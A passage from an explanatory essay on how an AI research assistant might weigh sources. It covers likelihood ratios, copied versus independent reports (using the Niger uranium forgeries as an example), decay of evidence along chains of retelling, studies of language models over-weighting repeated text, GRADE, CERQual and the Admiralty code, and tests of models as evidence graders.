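Suppose a source is reliable about a claim with probability *r*. A reliable source asserts the claim if and only if it is true. An unreliable source asserts it with probability *a* whether or not it is true, perhaps because it makes a good story.

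If the claim is true, the report could come from a reliable source or from an unreliable one that happened to be right, so its probability is r + (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would assert it, which has probability (1 − r)a. Dividing the first by the second gives:

likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r)a) ÷ ((1 − r)a)

When r and a are both 0.5, the ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3.

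The ratio depends heavily on a, which is easy to overlook. If unreliable sources nearly always repeat a popular story, so that a is 0.9, the ratio falls to about 2.1. If they would rarely make the claim on their own, so that a is 0.01, the ratio is 101. The same source can therefore be weak evidence for a popular rumour and strong evidence for a dull, specific fact.

### Three reports or one

A claim might start with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and have three sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the sources are independent, the ratios multiply to 27 and the odds become 27 to 99, a probability of about 21%. If the second and third sources copied the first without checking, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so they add no evidence. The combined ratio stays at 3, and the probability rises only to about 3%.

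Often the assistant merely suspects copying. Suppose there is an even chance that the second of two sources copied the first. The probability that both assert the claim is then:

if the claim is true: 0.75 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.656

if the claim is false: 0.25 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.156

The joint ratio is 0.656 ÷ 0.156, or 4.2, compared with 9 for two independent sources. It is below 6, the midpoint between 3 and 9, because agreement is itself a sign of copying. Independent sources seldom make the same false statement, so if the claim is false, the second source probably copied.

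Even a small chance of copying limits what a second source can add. If that chance is c, the second report can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 1 ÷ c, however reliable its author. With a 10% chance of copying, the limit is a factor of 10. An assistant that already has two good sources may gain more by checking whether they share an origin than by finding a third.

### The Niger uranium papers

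Before the 2003 Iraq war, the intelligence services of several countries seemed to agree that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service gave the CIA three reports of a deal. One offered the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons, according to the WMD Commission, which reviewed American intelligence on Iraq's weapons in 2005. A 2004 Talking Points Memo commentary identifies the service as Italian. Britain published a claim about African uranium in September 2002, and in November a French official told the State Department that France also had information about an attempted purchase.

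An Italian journalist brought the papers behind the deal to the US embassy in Rome that October, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. The journalist had got them from a source who wanted 15,000 euros. A State Department analyst soon suspected forgery, because another document with the same stamp described a military campaign that implausibly united Iraq and Iran. CIA analysts didn't ask for copies because they believed they already had the text word for word and the papers would add nothing.

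In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. In March the International Atomic Energy Agency examined papers about the alleged dealings and found that they were forged. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The day after the agency's finding, American officials learned that France had based its initial assessment on the same papers. The CIA withdrew the three original reports in April.

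The Italian reports, the French assessment and most of the American suspicions therefore had one origin. If each had a ratio of 3, an analyst who counted them separately would have multiplied the odds by 27 instead of 3. Asking a service about its sources might not have exposed the problem. In February 2003 the CIA wanted one foreign service to confirm that its information about a 1999 deal had not come from another service. The reply was that it was of "national origin", which doesn't reveal what the information was based on. (The published report blacks out the service's name.)

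Britain's claim is harder to assess because outsiders can't examine its sources or tell whether they were independent of one another. The official British review, in extracts printed in Fox News' *Raw Data*, found that Britain had intelligence from several sources about a visit to Niger by Iraqi officials in 1999, and did not have the forged papers when it made its assessment. The forgery therefore doesn't disprove the claim. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) quotes the review's account of an assessment from 2000 that uranium "could have been the subject of discussions", based partly on the fact that it made up three quarters of Niger's exports. An analyst who knew about the visit could have inferred that from trade figures, without any evidence of what the Iraqis discussed.

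Some of the remaining American evidence had separate origins, but it was very weak. A Navy report said that uranium for Iraq was in a warehouse in Benin, but an American officer later saw what looked like bales of cotton there. A fax found with a Somali businessman described a shipment of a similar size but did not mention uranium, Iraq or Niger. Each has a ratio close to 1, so multiplying the ratios adds little. In a June 2003 memorandum, the CIA conceded that, without the forged papers, there was not enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.

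### When agreement is impressive

Sources can be dependent even if none of them copied another's words. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2003) imagine a murder inquiry. One source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but that means little if the sources have talked to one another, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest. Bovens and Hartmann count sources as independent only if each observes the fact it reports and is not influenced by the other reports or the facts they describe. By that standard, a source that infers a uranium deal from Niger's exports does not count as a second independent source for the deal.

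Their mathematics agrees with the simple model. They write p for the probability that a source makes a report if it is true, and q for the probability if it is false. The formula in Bovens and Hartmann (2004), in *Coherence*, for n independent and equally reliable sources that report the same thing, amounts to:

probability after the reports = prior ÷ (prior + (1 − prior) × (q ÷ p)ⁿ)

Here q ÷ p is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio. With a prior of 0.01, three reports and a q ÷ p of one third, the posterior probability is again about 21%.

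In one published example, two witnesses independently name the same house in Tokyo as the place where a body is hidden. Suppose the city has a million houses, each witness has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness picks a house at random. After one witness, the chance that the body is there is about 50%. After two, it is more than 99.999%. If the witnesses only had to say which half of the city the body was in, one witness would raise the chance to 75% and two would raise it to 90%. The claim about a single house starts out less likely but ends up better supported, because two unreliable witnesses would almost never pick the same house by accident. The chapter *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

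This reasoning is fragile if one witness may have copied the other. A 1% chance that the second witness copied the first reduces the near-certainty about the house to about 98%, and a 50% chance reduces it to 60%. When two web pages agree on an odd detail, an assistant should therefore consider both that the writers had separate access to the truth and that they share a source, as with Bellamy's 555 glaciers.

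Agreement also can't make individually worthless sources useful as evidence. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1, their combined ratio is also 1. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, discusses several proofs that, under certain conditions, coherence cannot make a claim more probable. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that such results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. For example, if two strangers both mention a stopped clock in the hall, that is some reason to think both were in the house.

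### How evidence fades along a chain

A chain of retellings weakens even a good eyewitness's testimony. For example, a witness with an r of 0.9 and an a of 0.5 has a ratio of 19. Ten people then pass the story along. Each repeats it faithfully with probability 0.9, and otherwise has an even chance of asserting the claim, whatever they heard.

The last report depends on the truth only if the witness was reliable and every retelling was faithful. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.31. Replacing r with 0.31 in the formula gives a ratio of about 1.9.

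| Retellings | Chance that the chain is unbroken | Likelihood ratio of the last report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 19 |
| 1 | 81% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 53% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 31% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2 |

The calculation assumes a single line of tellers who make random mistakes and never check the story. If the tenth teller checks it against the eyewitness's own letter, the story is again only one retelling from the witness and the ratio returns to 9.5. Mistakes that lean one way do more damage than random ones. If every unfaithful teller asserts the claim, perhaps because it makes a better story, the ratio after ten retellings is about 1.5. As Vansina points out, people also blend versions from several tellers, so the assumption of a single line fails. Blending can help or hurt, depending on whether those tellers had separate origins.

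Language models can form such chains too. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate a text repeatedly, each time from the previous output, and found that longer chains generally distorted it more. In an earlier rumour experiment, 15 model agents relayed a message with high fidelity after being told to do so "as accurately as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran the experiment with and without that instruction and attributed the high fidelity to the instruction. A research system that passes notes between components should therefore tell them to be accurate. It would be safer still to give the last component the original passage, so that it doesn't have to rely on the retellings.

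### Claims that start at 1 in 10,000

A fringe claim needs much more evidence than an ordinary one because it starts with lower odds. Suppose the claim that Roman sailors reached Brazil has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. Fifty websites that retell one book, with a combined likelihood ratio of 3, raise it to 0.03%. Three independent sources, each with a ratio of 3, raise it to about 0.27%. The claim would need nine such sources to become more likely than not.

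Strong evidence raises the probability much faster. If archaeologists found a Roman wreck in a securely dated layer of a Brazilian bay, and that find had a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the probability would rise to about 9%. A second such find, by another team at another site, would raise it to 99%.

Under the model, overturning a low prior requires largely separate kinds of evidence. Geologists abandoned their early view of the Cascadia fault once they had such evidence against it. Their change of view counts against the objection that low priors protect whatever specialists already believe. According to that objection, an assistant that starts by treating an unorthodox idea as nearly impossible will explain away the early evidence, and the idea may never get a fair hearing.

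The danger is greater when a low prior is rounded down to zero. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, argue that ignoring such theories can seriously distort both the mathematics and the history of science. Suppose an observation is certain if a fringe theory is true and has a one-in-a-million chance if the theory is false. Making that observation would move the theory from odds of 9,999 to 1 against to about 100 to 1 in favour, but an assistant that had given the theory zero probability would still give it zero.

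Part of the objection is still valid, because somebody has to choose the prior. A claim that specialists have tested and rejected deserves a low prior, but a claim that nobody has examined shouldn't get the same one just because it appears on an amateur's website. Expert agreement can also rest on copying, as Greenberg found for the amyloid claim, so an assistant should count the independent sources behind the orthodox view as carefully as those behind its rival.

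The assistant can also try a second prior to see whether the answer changes. With a prior of 1 in 100, three independent sources of ordinary quality raise the probability of the Roman voyage to only 21%, while the two wrecks make it nearly certain with either prior. The choice of prior matters most when the evidence is of middling strength, and the assistant should then say that its conclusion depends on that choice.

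An improbable report is also evidence about the reliability of the person who makes it. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* observes that one apparent lie or sign of credulity can count against a witness's later testimony, although a joke at a birthday party needn't. An assistant should therefore start with a lower r when a website that has already promoted several disproved voyages reports another.

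### How language models count repeated reports

Language models often give repeated text more weight than this arithmetic justifies. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), Griffin and colleagues found in 2023 that an early OpenAI model, like people, rated statements as truer when it had seen them before. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separates the effect of repeated text from that of having more sources.

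Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, place or product. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers first measured each model's choice with no source named. They then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, individuals or social media users and measured how much the probabilities changed. Each of the 7,440 conflicts appeared in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position. The models generally preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

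The researchers next set a government agency against social media in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

When two tables gave the social media version, all 13 models switched to it, even if both tables came from one user. When two users shared a single table, the models kept preferring the government's version. They were evidently responding much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore their original preference.

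Their remedy was to train a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer as if it had seen each table only once. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, saw the conflict without repetition. The student saw it both ways, and training reduced this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × (difference from the teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference from the teacher with repetition)

Both terms used the teacher's answer without repetition as the target. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in a test of government agencies against unattributed information, while keeping 72.5% of the original preference for the agencies. It also worked on kinds of source absent from the training. Schuster and colleagues note that removing duplicates would have solved their artificial problem, but that real collections are harder to clean. Their models had to choose an answer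 without written reasoning, so current research assistants may behave differently.

Copies are common in real news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles closely matched one from another outlet. In a sample of matching pairs, most shared an agency story, an owner or a syndicated article. The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true.

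| Model | Accepted after one report | After three copies | After three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model that used the note about copying correctly would accept a claim backed by labelled copies about as often as one backed by a single report. The note had little effect on the two smaller models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro discounted the copies too heavily and rejected true claims as well as false ones. Copies of a report together provide as much evidence as the report alone, so a warning about copying shouldn't reduce their value to nothing.

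Removing the copies before giving reports to the models worked better. In a simulated news stream, showing the models one report from each group of detected copies reduced their acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and their acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points. However, the detector compared wording and missed every article that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore built a second test, which measures how many of an article's names, dates, numbers and quotations are missing from an earlier one. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of ordinary articles that shared a source, because journalists usually add details. Neither test can detect when separate outlets have agreed to tell the same lie.

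Research assistants can also cite copies of one source as if they were separate evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had passed a check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web pages that went back to one origin, so a reader would have thought the answer better supported than it was. The researchers trained a model to grade this and related faults, then used its grades to train another model. A separate judge's average score for the second model's answers rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 7. The scale measures how an answer uses its sources, so the higher score doesn't mean that more answers were true.

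### When repetition is fair evidence

Repetition is good evidence about what people heard or believed. If forty parish magazines in 1915 printed the story of the angels at Mons, that shows how far it had spread, even if thirty-nine copied the first. An assistant that removes duplicates should therefore keep a list of who published them and when.

A copy can also support the claim if the person who copied it checked it first. Suppose an editor reprints every true report but only four in five false ones. A reprint is then 1.25 times as likely if the report is true as if it is false (1 ÷ 0.8). If ten editors each checked the report independently, their reprints would have a combined ratio of about 9. If all ten checked it by calling the same press office, the combined ratio would still be only 1.25.

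## Grading how certain the evidence makes a claim

An assistant may know who made each source, where the claim began and which sources copied others, but the reader mostly wants to know how far to believe the claim. A *certainty grade* is a label, such as high, moderate, low or very low, for how far a body of evidence supports a claim. Medicine and intelligence work use coarse scales like this instead of multiplying likelihood ratios, because nobody knows the ratios for most real sources.

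### GRADE in medicine

The most widely used scale for medical evidence is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. According to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025), GRADE's guidance had become scattered and partly out of date over 20 years. Its developers therefore restated the essentials in a series of *BMJ* articles called Core GRADE.

Reviewers use GRADE to compare ways of caring for patients. They first define the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). For example, they might ask whether a vaccine, compared with a placebo, prevents cholera in adults and children. For each outcome, they then grade the evidence from all the studies together, so the evidence that a vaccine prevents cholera can get a high grade while the evidence on its side effects gets a low one.

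*Systematic review and meta-analysis of specific external Chinese herbal medicines* defines four grades of certainty. High means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to their estimate. Moderate means it is probably close, low means it may be substantially different, and very low means it is probably substantially different.

In *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high certainty. Evidence from observational studies, which follow patients whose treatment was not assigned by chance, starts at low certainty, as in *Evaluating phone call follow-ups in Sub-Saharan Africa*. In these studies, healthier people may choose a treatment more often, for instance, and make it look better than it is. Reviewers then raise or lower the grade for any of eight reasons.

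| Reason | Direction | What the reviewers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Faults in the studies that could distort the result, such as losing track of many patients |
| Inconsistency | Down | Results that differ for no known reason |
| Indirectness | Down | Patients, treatments or outcomes unlike those in the question |
| Imprecision | Down | Few patients or a wide range of plausible effects |
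| Publication bias | Down | Signs that disappointing studies went unpublished |
| Large effect | Up | A difference too big for the studies' faults to explain easily |
| Dose–response gradient | Up | Larger doses with larger effects |
| Opposing confounding | Up | Differences between the groups that should have hidden the effect, as when sicker patients got the drug and still did better |

*Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation* raises grades only for observational evidence. It counts an effect as large if the relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) is above 2 or below 0.5 in at least two studies. A relative risk above 5 or below 0.2 raises the grade further.

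One example is a review of cholera vaccines by Cochrane, a non-profit that reviews medical evidence. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reprints the review's main results, including those for two doses of the vaccine Shanchol.

| Follow-up | Trials | Participants | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Cases prevented | Certainty |
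|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 | 241,631 | 0.63 (0.47 to 0.85) | 37% | High |
| Two years | 2 | 168,540 | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81) | 64% | Moderate |
| Five years | 1 | 54,519 | 0.20 (0.15 to 0.26) | 80% | High |

All three results come from randomised trials, so they start at high certainty. The two-year result lost a level. Its interval runs from 19% to 84% of cases prevented, much wider than the five-year trial's, even though its two trials had three times as many participants. The two trials probably disagreed with each other, which GRADE counts as inconsistency and which would explain the lower rating.

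Whether an interval is too wide depends on the question. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has reviewers choose exactly what they are rating before they assess imprecision. Every value in the two-year interval is consistent with the claim that the vaccine prevents some cholera, but only some values are consistent with the claim that it prevents at least half of cases, so imprecision would lower the grade for the second claim. Similarly, the insurer's ledger is better evidence that the mill had a fire than that the fire did £400 of damage.

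An assistant can't assume that a review will include a certainty grade. Only 39 of the 246 reviews examined in *Evaluating Certainty of Evidence Assessment in Systematic Reviews of Yoga for Health* rated certainty. Two more used the framework to rate individual studies, which it isn't meant for.

### Testimony and GRADE-CERQual

Interviews don't yield a relative risk, so reviewers assess findings from them with GRADE-CERQual, which rates how well a finding represents the thing it describes, as *Integrating Oral Health Into Occupational Therapy* explains. It has four components. Methodological limitations are faults in how researchers gathered and analysed the material. Coherence is how clearly the finding fits the material, adequacy is how much material there is and how rich it is, and relevance is whether the material comes from the setting in question.

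These components suit folklore quite well. They can be applied, for example, to the finding that peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast told of a great earthquake and a flood from the sea. Ludwin and colleagues chose their stories partly for clarity, which is a methodological limitation. Coherence is imperfect because four of the nine dated stories mention no shaking. The stories are detailed, but most of the region's traditions may have disappeared, so adequacy is doubtful. Relevance is good because the stories come from the right coast. A reviewer might reasonably rate the certainty as moderate. That grade would apply only to the claim that people told these stories, and the claim that the flood happened would need a separate grade.

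In *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, every finding started with a grade of high. The reviewers typically lowered the grade one level for a moderate concern about one component with minor concerns about others, and two levels for a serious concern or several moderate ones. Other reviewers are more lenient. *Retention in trials* found that some people struggled to engage with a trial because they had just received a diagnosis. It graded this finding moderate despite moderate concerns about both adequacy and relevance, while the first team's rule would have made it low.

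### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. The code rates the source with a letter and the information with a number, so A3 means a possibly true report from a completely reliable source.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
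| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

According to *Intelligence source and information reliability*, E is for a source with a history of invalid information and F is for one that nobody has enough information to evaluate. A county record office that the assistant has never heard of therefore gets an F. Claims are graded on a separate scale, so a reliable source can still get a poor grade for a particular claim. David Bellamy's letter to *New Scientist* about 555 growing glaciers might get B5, with B because the magazine is usually reliable and 5 because the claim was improbable.

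In practice, people tend to merge the two judgements. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite a 1968 study in which most of the codes people assigned were matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. They also describe a 1975 experiment by Samet with US Army captains. Given a coded report about each of two camps, the captains chose which camp was more likely to be attacked. They separately gave a probability for each code. In a third of cases, the probabilities contradicted the choice or did not distinguish the two codes.

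Kelly and colleagues had 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public rate coded information twice. An earlier study had found that people were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1. The new experiments didn't confirm this, and a reanalysis suggested that the earlier result came largely from the scoring formula. Analysts were about as consistent as the public, but their ratings depended on the wording of the question. They rated A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy the information was, but rated E1 slightly higher when asked how likely it was to be accurate. Models may behave differently, but accuracy is still the right thing to ask them about.

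A rating of 1 also requires independent sources. The Italian and French reports about uranium from Niger were not independent, but an analyst who had seen both could easily have given the claim a 1.

### What transfers to historical claims

An assistant can grade each claim separately and write down the reasons, as GRADE does. Several of GRADE's reasons also apply outside medicine. The 1980 letter about hospital patients is indirect evidence about people who take opioids at home for years. Neglecting the critical β-amyloid papers had much the same effect as publication bias.

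GRADE's starting levels don't suit history. Nobody can randomise past events, so a historian who applied GRADE literally would start every claim at low, including the claim that Gaskell published *Mary Barton* in 1848. A single event also has no average effect to estimate and usually no dose. *Occupational Therapy Within Integrated Community Care Systems* deals with this by using GRADE only for measured outcomes, CERQual only for qualitative findings, and neither for policies that documents recorded directly. Most of the historical facts an assistant reports are also recorded directly in documents.

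### A proposed table for mixed sources

The table below is an untested proposal for grading such facts. Before grading, the assistant removes any source shown to be forged, because no other strength can make up for forgery. Each claim then starts at high and loses one level for each concern and two for each serious concern, but can't fall below very low.

| Criterion | No concern | Concern (one level down) | Serious concern (two levels down) |
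|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Several people have examined the source and found nothing wrong | Only one person reports having seen it, or there is a gap in its custody | There are strong signs of forgery or heavy editing |
| Access to the facts | The author saw the event, or recorded it at the time from people who did | The author heard of it much later, or it is a tradition a few centuries old | The author was free to invent, or had no way of knowing |
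| Independence | Sources with separate origins agree | There is one origin, or nobody knows how many | The accounts probably go back to a guess or an invention |
| Directness | The sources state the claim itself | The claim requires an inference from what they state | The sources concern other people, places or events |
| Fit with physical evidence | None should be expected; or it agrees on a detail that could have been wrong, which raises the grade one level | Traces are missing where some should survive | Traces contradict the claim |

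Three claims from earlier sections come out very differently.

| Criterion | A great earthquake struck Cascadia in January 1700 | A wave destroyed a village at Pachena Bay that night | Soldiers at Mons spoke of visions before Machen's story appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | No concern: historians have checked the Japanese documents | No concern: a recording of a named teller survives | Serious: the one early entry comes from edited letters, and the originals lack it |
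| Access to the facts | No concern: officials recorded the waves at the time | Concern: the story spans about seven generations | Concern: the accounts are mostly second-hand |
| Independence | No concern: reports from several places agree | Concern: there is one story | Serious: most accounts probably go back to Machen |
| Directness | Concern: the documents describe waves in Japan, so the place is an inference | No concern | No concern |
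| Physical evidence | One level up: cedar roots date from the same winter | No change: the trees confirm the earthquake but don't show what happened to the village | No change |
| Grade | High | Low | Very low |

Without the cedar roots, the first claim would have stayed at moderate. A very low grade means the evidence gives a claim little support, but the claim could still be true. If the assistant has good evidence that a claim is false, it should grade the opposite claim. For example, the claim that a researcher invented bixonimania deserves a high grade.

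The forged papers about Himmler show a weakness in the table. In early 2005 they would have raised two concerns. Only Martin Allen had reported seeing them, which put their authenticity in doubt, and the murder claim had no other source, so the claim would have been graded low. If a few more historians had ordered the files and noticed nothing wrong, the concern about authenticity would have disappeared and the grade would have risen to moderate, even though the only evidence for the murder was forged. "No concern" therefore has to come with a note of what somebody checked, such as the wording, the custody or the ink.

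### Language models as graders

Researchers have tested models on several parts of this work. Parkington, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, used GPT-5 to apply GRADE to ten studies of virtual-reality exercise for depression. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) compared a semi-automatic tool with human raters on 115 Cochrane reviews. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* covered only risk of bias. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) used a checklist of what a paper should report. Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, tested whether their system could extract facts from clinical-trial documents, such as the number of participants.

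Raw agreement can mislead because two raters who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The semi-automatic tool agreed with people on 63.2% of grades. A kappa of 0.44 implies that they would have agreed on about 34% by chance, since (0.632 − 0.343) ÷ (1 − 0.343) is 0.44. Another measure, AC1, also corrects for chance agreement, but in a different way. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

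| Test | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels and Cummins | Extracting facts | AC1 of 0.94 for trial protocols and 0.81 for published results |
| *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* | Reporting checklist | 85.0%, AC1 of 0.83 |
| *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* | Overall risk of bias | 57.5% or 70% with Cochrane's judgements, depending on the effect assessed |
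| Parkington and colleagues | GRADE, overall certainty | Kappa of 0.65 in GPT-5's Auto mode and 0.70 in Agent mode |
| *Toward automating GRADE classification* | GRADE, overall certainty | 63.2%, kappa of 0.44 |

The tests used different measures and models, but agreement was generally higher for finding what a document states than for judging how much it proves. People disagree about such judgements too. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports that human reviewers agree with one another at most about 80% of the time on overall risk of bias, and that the model did better than some human pairs and worse than the best ones.

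The GPT-5 result is weaker than its kappa suggests. Parkington and colleagues tested only ten studies and graded each one separately, which is the misuse that the yoga analysis identified. They also report an accuracy of only 0.58 for Agent mode. Kappa can't exceed raw agreement, so the accuracy and the kappa must measure different things. GPT-5 tended to mark evidence down more severely than people did. Its Deep Research mode failed the task altogether and repeated its answer to an earlier task. Parkington and colleagues ran the test in October 2025, and later models may do better.

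Polzak and colleagues tested whether models account for weak evidence. They gave 24 models the studies behind 284 conclusions from Cochrane reviews and asked whether a treatment's effect was higher, lower, no different, uncertain or impossible to assess. DeepSeek V3, the best model they highlight, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time. Accuracy fell as the reviewers' certainty fell, and the models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain". Telling the models to grade the evidence first didn't remove this pattern.

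DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the reviewers' conclusion, and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a lack of scepticism. But DeepSeek V3 itself judged whether each study agreed, so some of the gap may just reflect how hard it found the questions. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before.

Kurate also gives papers an overall grade from A to F, but Vowels and Cummins checked only the extracted facts against experts. The system separately checks for faults that disqualify a paper whatever its grade, such as compromised randomisation or main claims that the results don't support. It excluded 72 of the 280 papers graded A. An average can hide such a fault, so the proposed table likewise removes forgeries before it counts levels.

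In *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, models agreed with people most closely on tools that define each possible answer well, which suggests that clear definitions help. A model may still be biased. In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated weak studies more favourably than people did, and strong ones less favourably.

GRADE's developers are building an official tool called GRADErater, based on explicit decision rules and human oversight (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026, *AI-enabled GRADE*). *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists choices that a person must still make or check, including the question itself and the smallest difference that would matter to patients. It appears that no one has published a test of a model grading claims from folklore or archives.

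### Scores by type of source

A cheaper approach is to give each type of source a fixed reliability score. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this in a search system with 120 health documents. Such a system normally ranks documents by how closely their text matches the question. Theirs used:

ranking score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type

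The reliability scores were set by judgement: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-written text.

The test used ten questions and looked at the top five results for each. With the reliability scores, relevant results rose from 24 of the 50 places to 36 (0.48 to 0.72), but a document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, whether or not it was true. The collection contained ten false documents, all labelled as AI-written or as users' posts. These took 16 of the 50 places under the ordinary ranking and 14 with the reliability scores. For two of the ten questions, they took more places with the scores than without them. With so few questions, a difference of two places could easily be chance.

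The documents in that test were labelled correctly, but Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that a forger could get round the penalty by mislabelling a document. Suppose a false document has a similarity of 0.8. It scores 0.24 if it is labelled as AI-written, but 0.76 if somebody passes it off as a peer-reviewed paper. That is higher than the score of a genuine paper with a similarity of 0.7, which is about 0.67.

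A good venue can also publish a bad claim without any forgery. The *Cureus* article that cited the bixonimania preprints would have scored 0.95 until its retraction, and so would the reviews that spread the amyloid claim. An unknown source scores lower than a user's post, so a small archive the system doesn't recognise would rank below an anonymous comment about it. Scores like these are reasonable for deciding what to read first, provided the assistant also reads some unknown sources. But they shouldn't decide a claim's grade, because every statement in a source gets the same score.

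### Objections to grading

Trained people often grade the same evidence differently. *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture* didn't adopt the grades in published reviews, because some might have been stricter than others, and had two reviewers grade everything again. Defenders of grading can reply that unaided judgement varies too, and that written reasons at least show where two raters disagreed. The two CERQual teams applied different rules, for example, but anyone can see which rule each one used. Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for a second rater. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment*, a model assessed the same reviews 60 times and always gave the same answer on 18 of 27 items. Such consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the answers are correct.

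Grades can also look more exact than they are. The proposed table treats a concern about authenticity as equal to one about directness when it subtracts levels, but the two don't always matter equally. Still, four broad levels imply less precision than a figure such as 77%, and an assistant can depart from the table's result if it gives a reason. In a letter to the *BMJ* about *Why Core GRADE is needed*, a reader makes the related complaint that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. This complaint is harder to answer, because anyone can quote "moderate certainty" without the reasons behind it.

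Criteria based on documents may also work against knowledge that people never wrote down. In the proposed table, a tradition loses a level for its age, and often another because a collector visited the community only once, so it will seldom be graded above low, however carefully people passed it on. CERQual partly addresses this by treating what people say as evidence in its own right, so a report can give a high grade to the claim that a community tells a certain story. Physical evidence can also raise the grade for the event itself. At Pachena Bay, for example, someone could dig at the village site and look for sand left by the wave. Until someone funds the digging, the low grade partly reflects which places researchers have chosen to study. The assistant should state that reason beside the grade, so that readers don't take it as a judgement on the people who tell the story.

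## Recording where each claim came from and wording it accordingly

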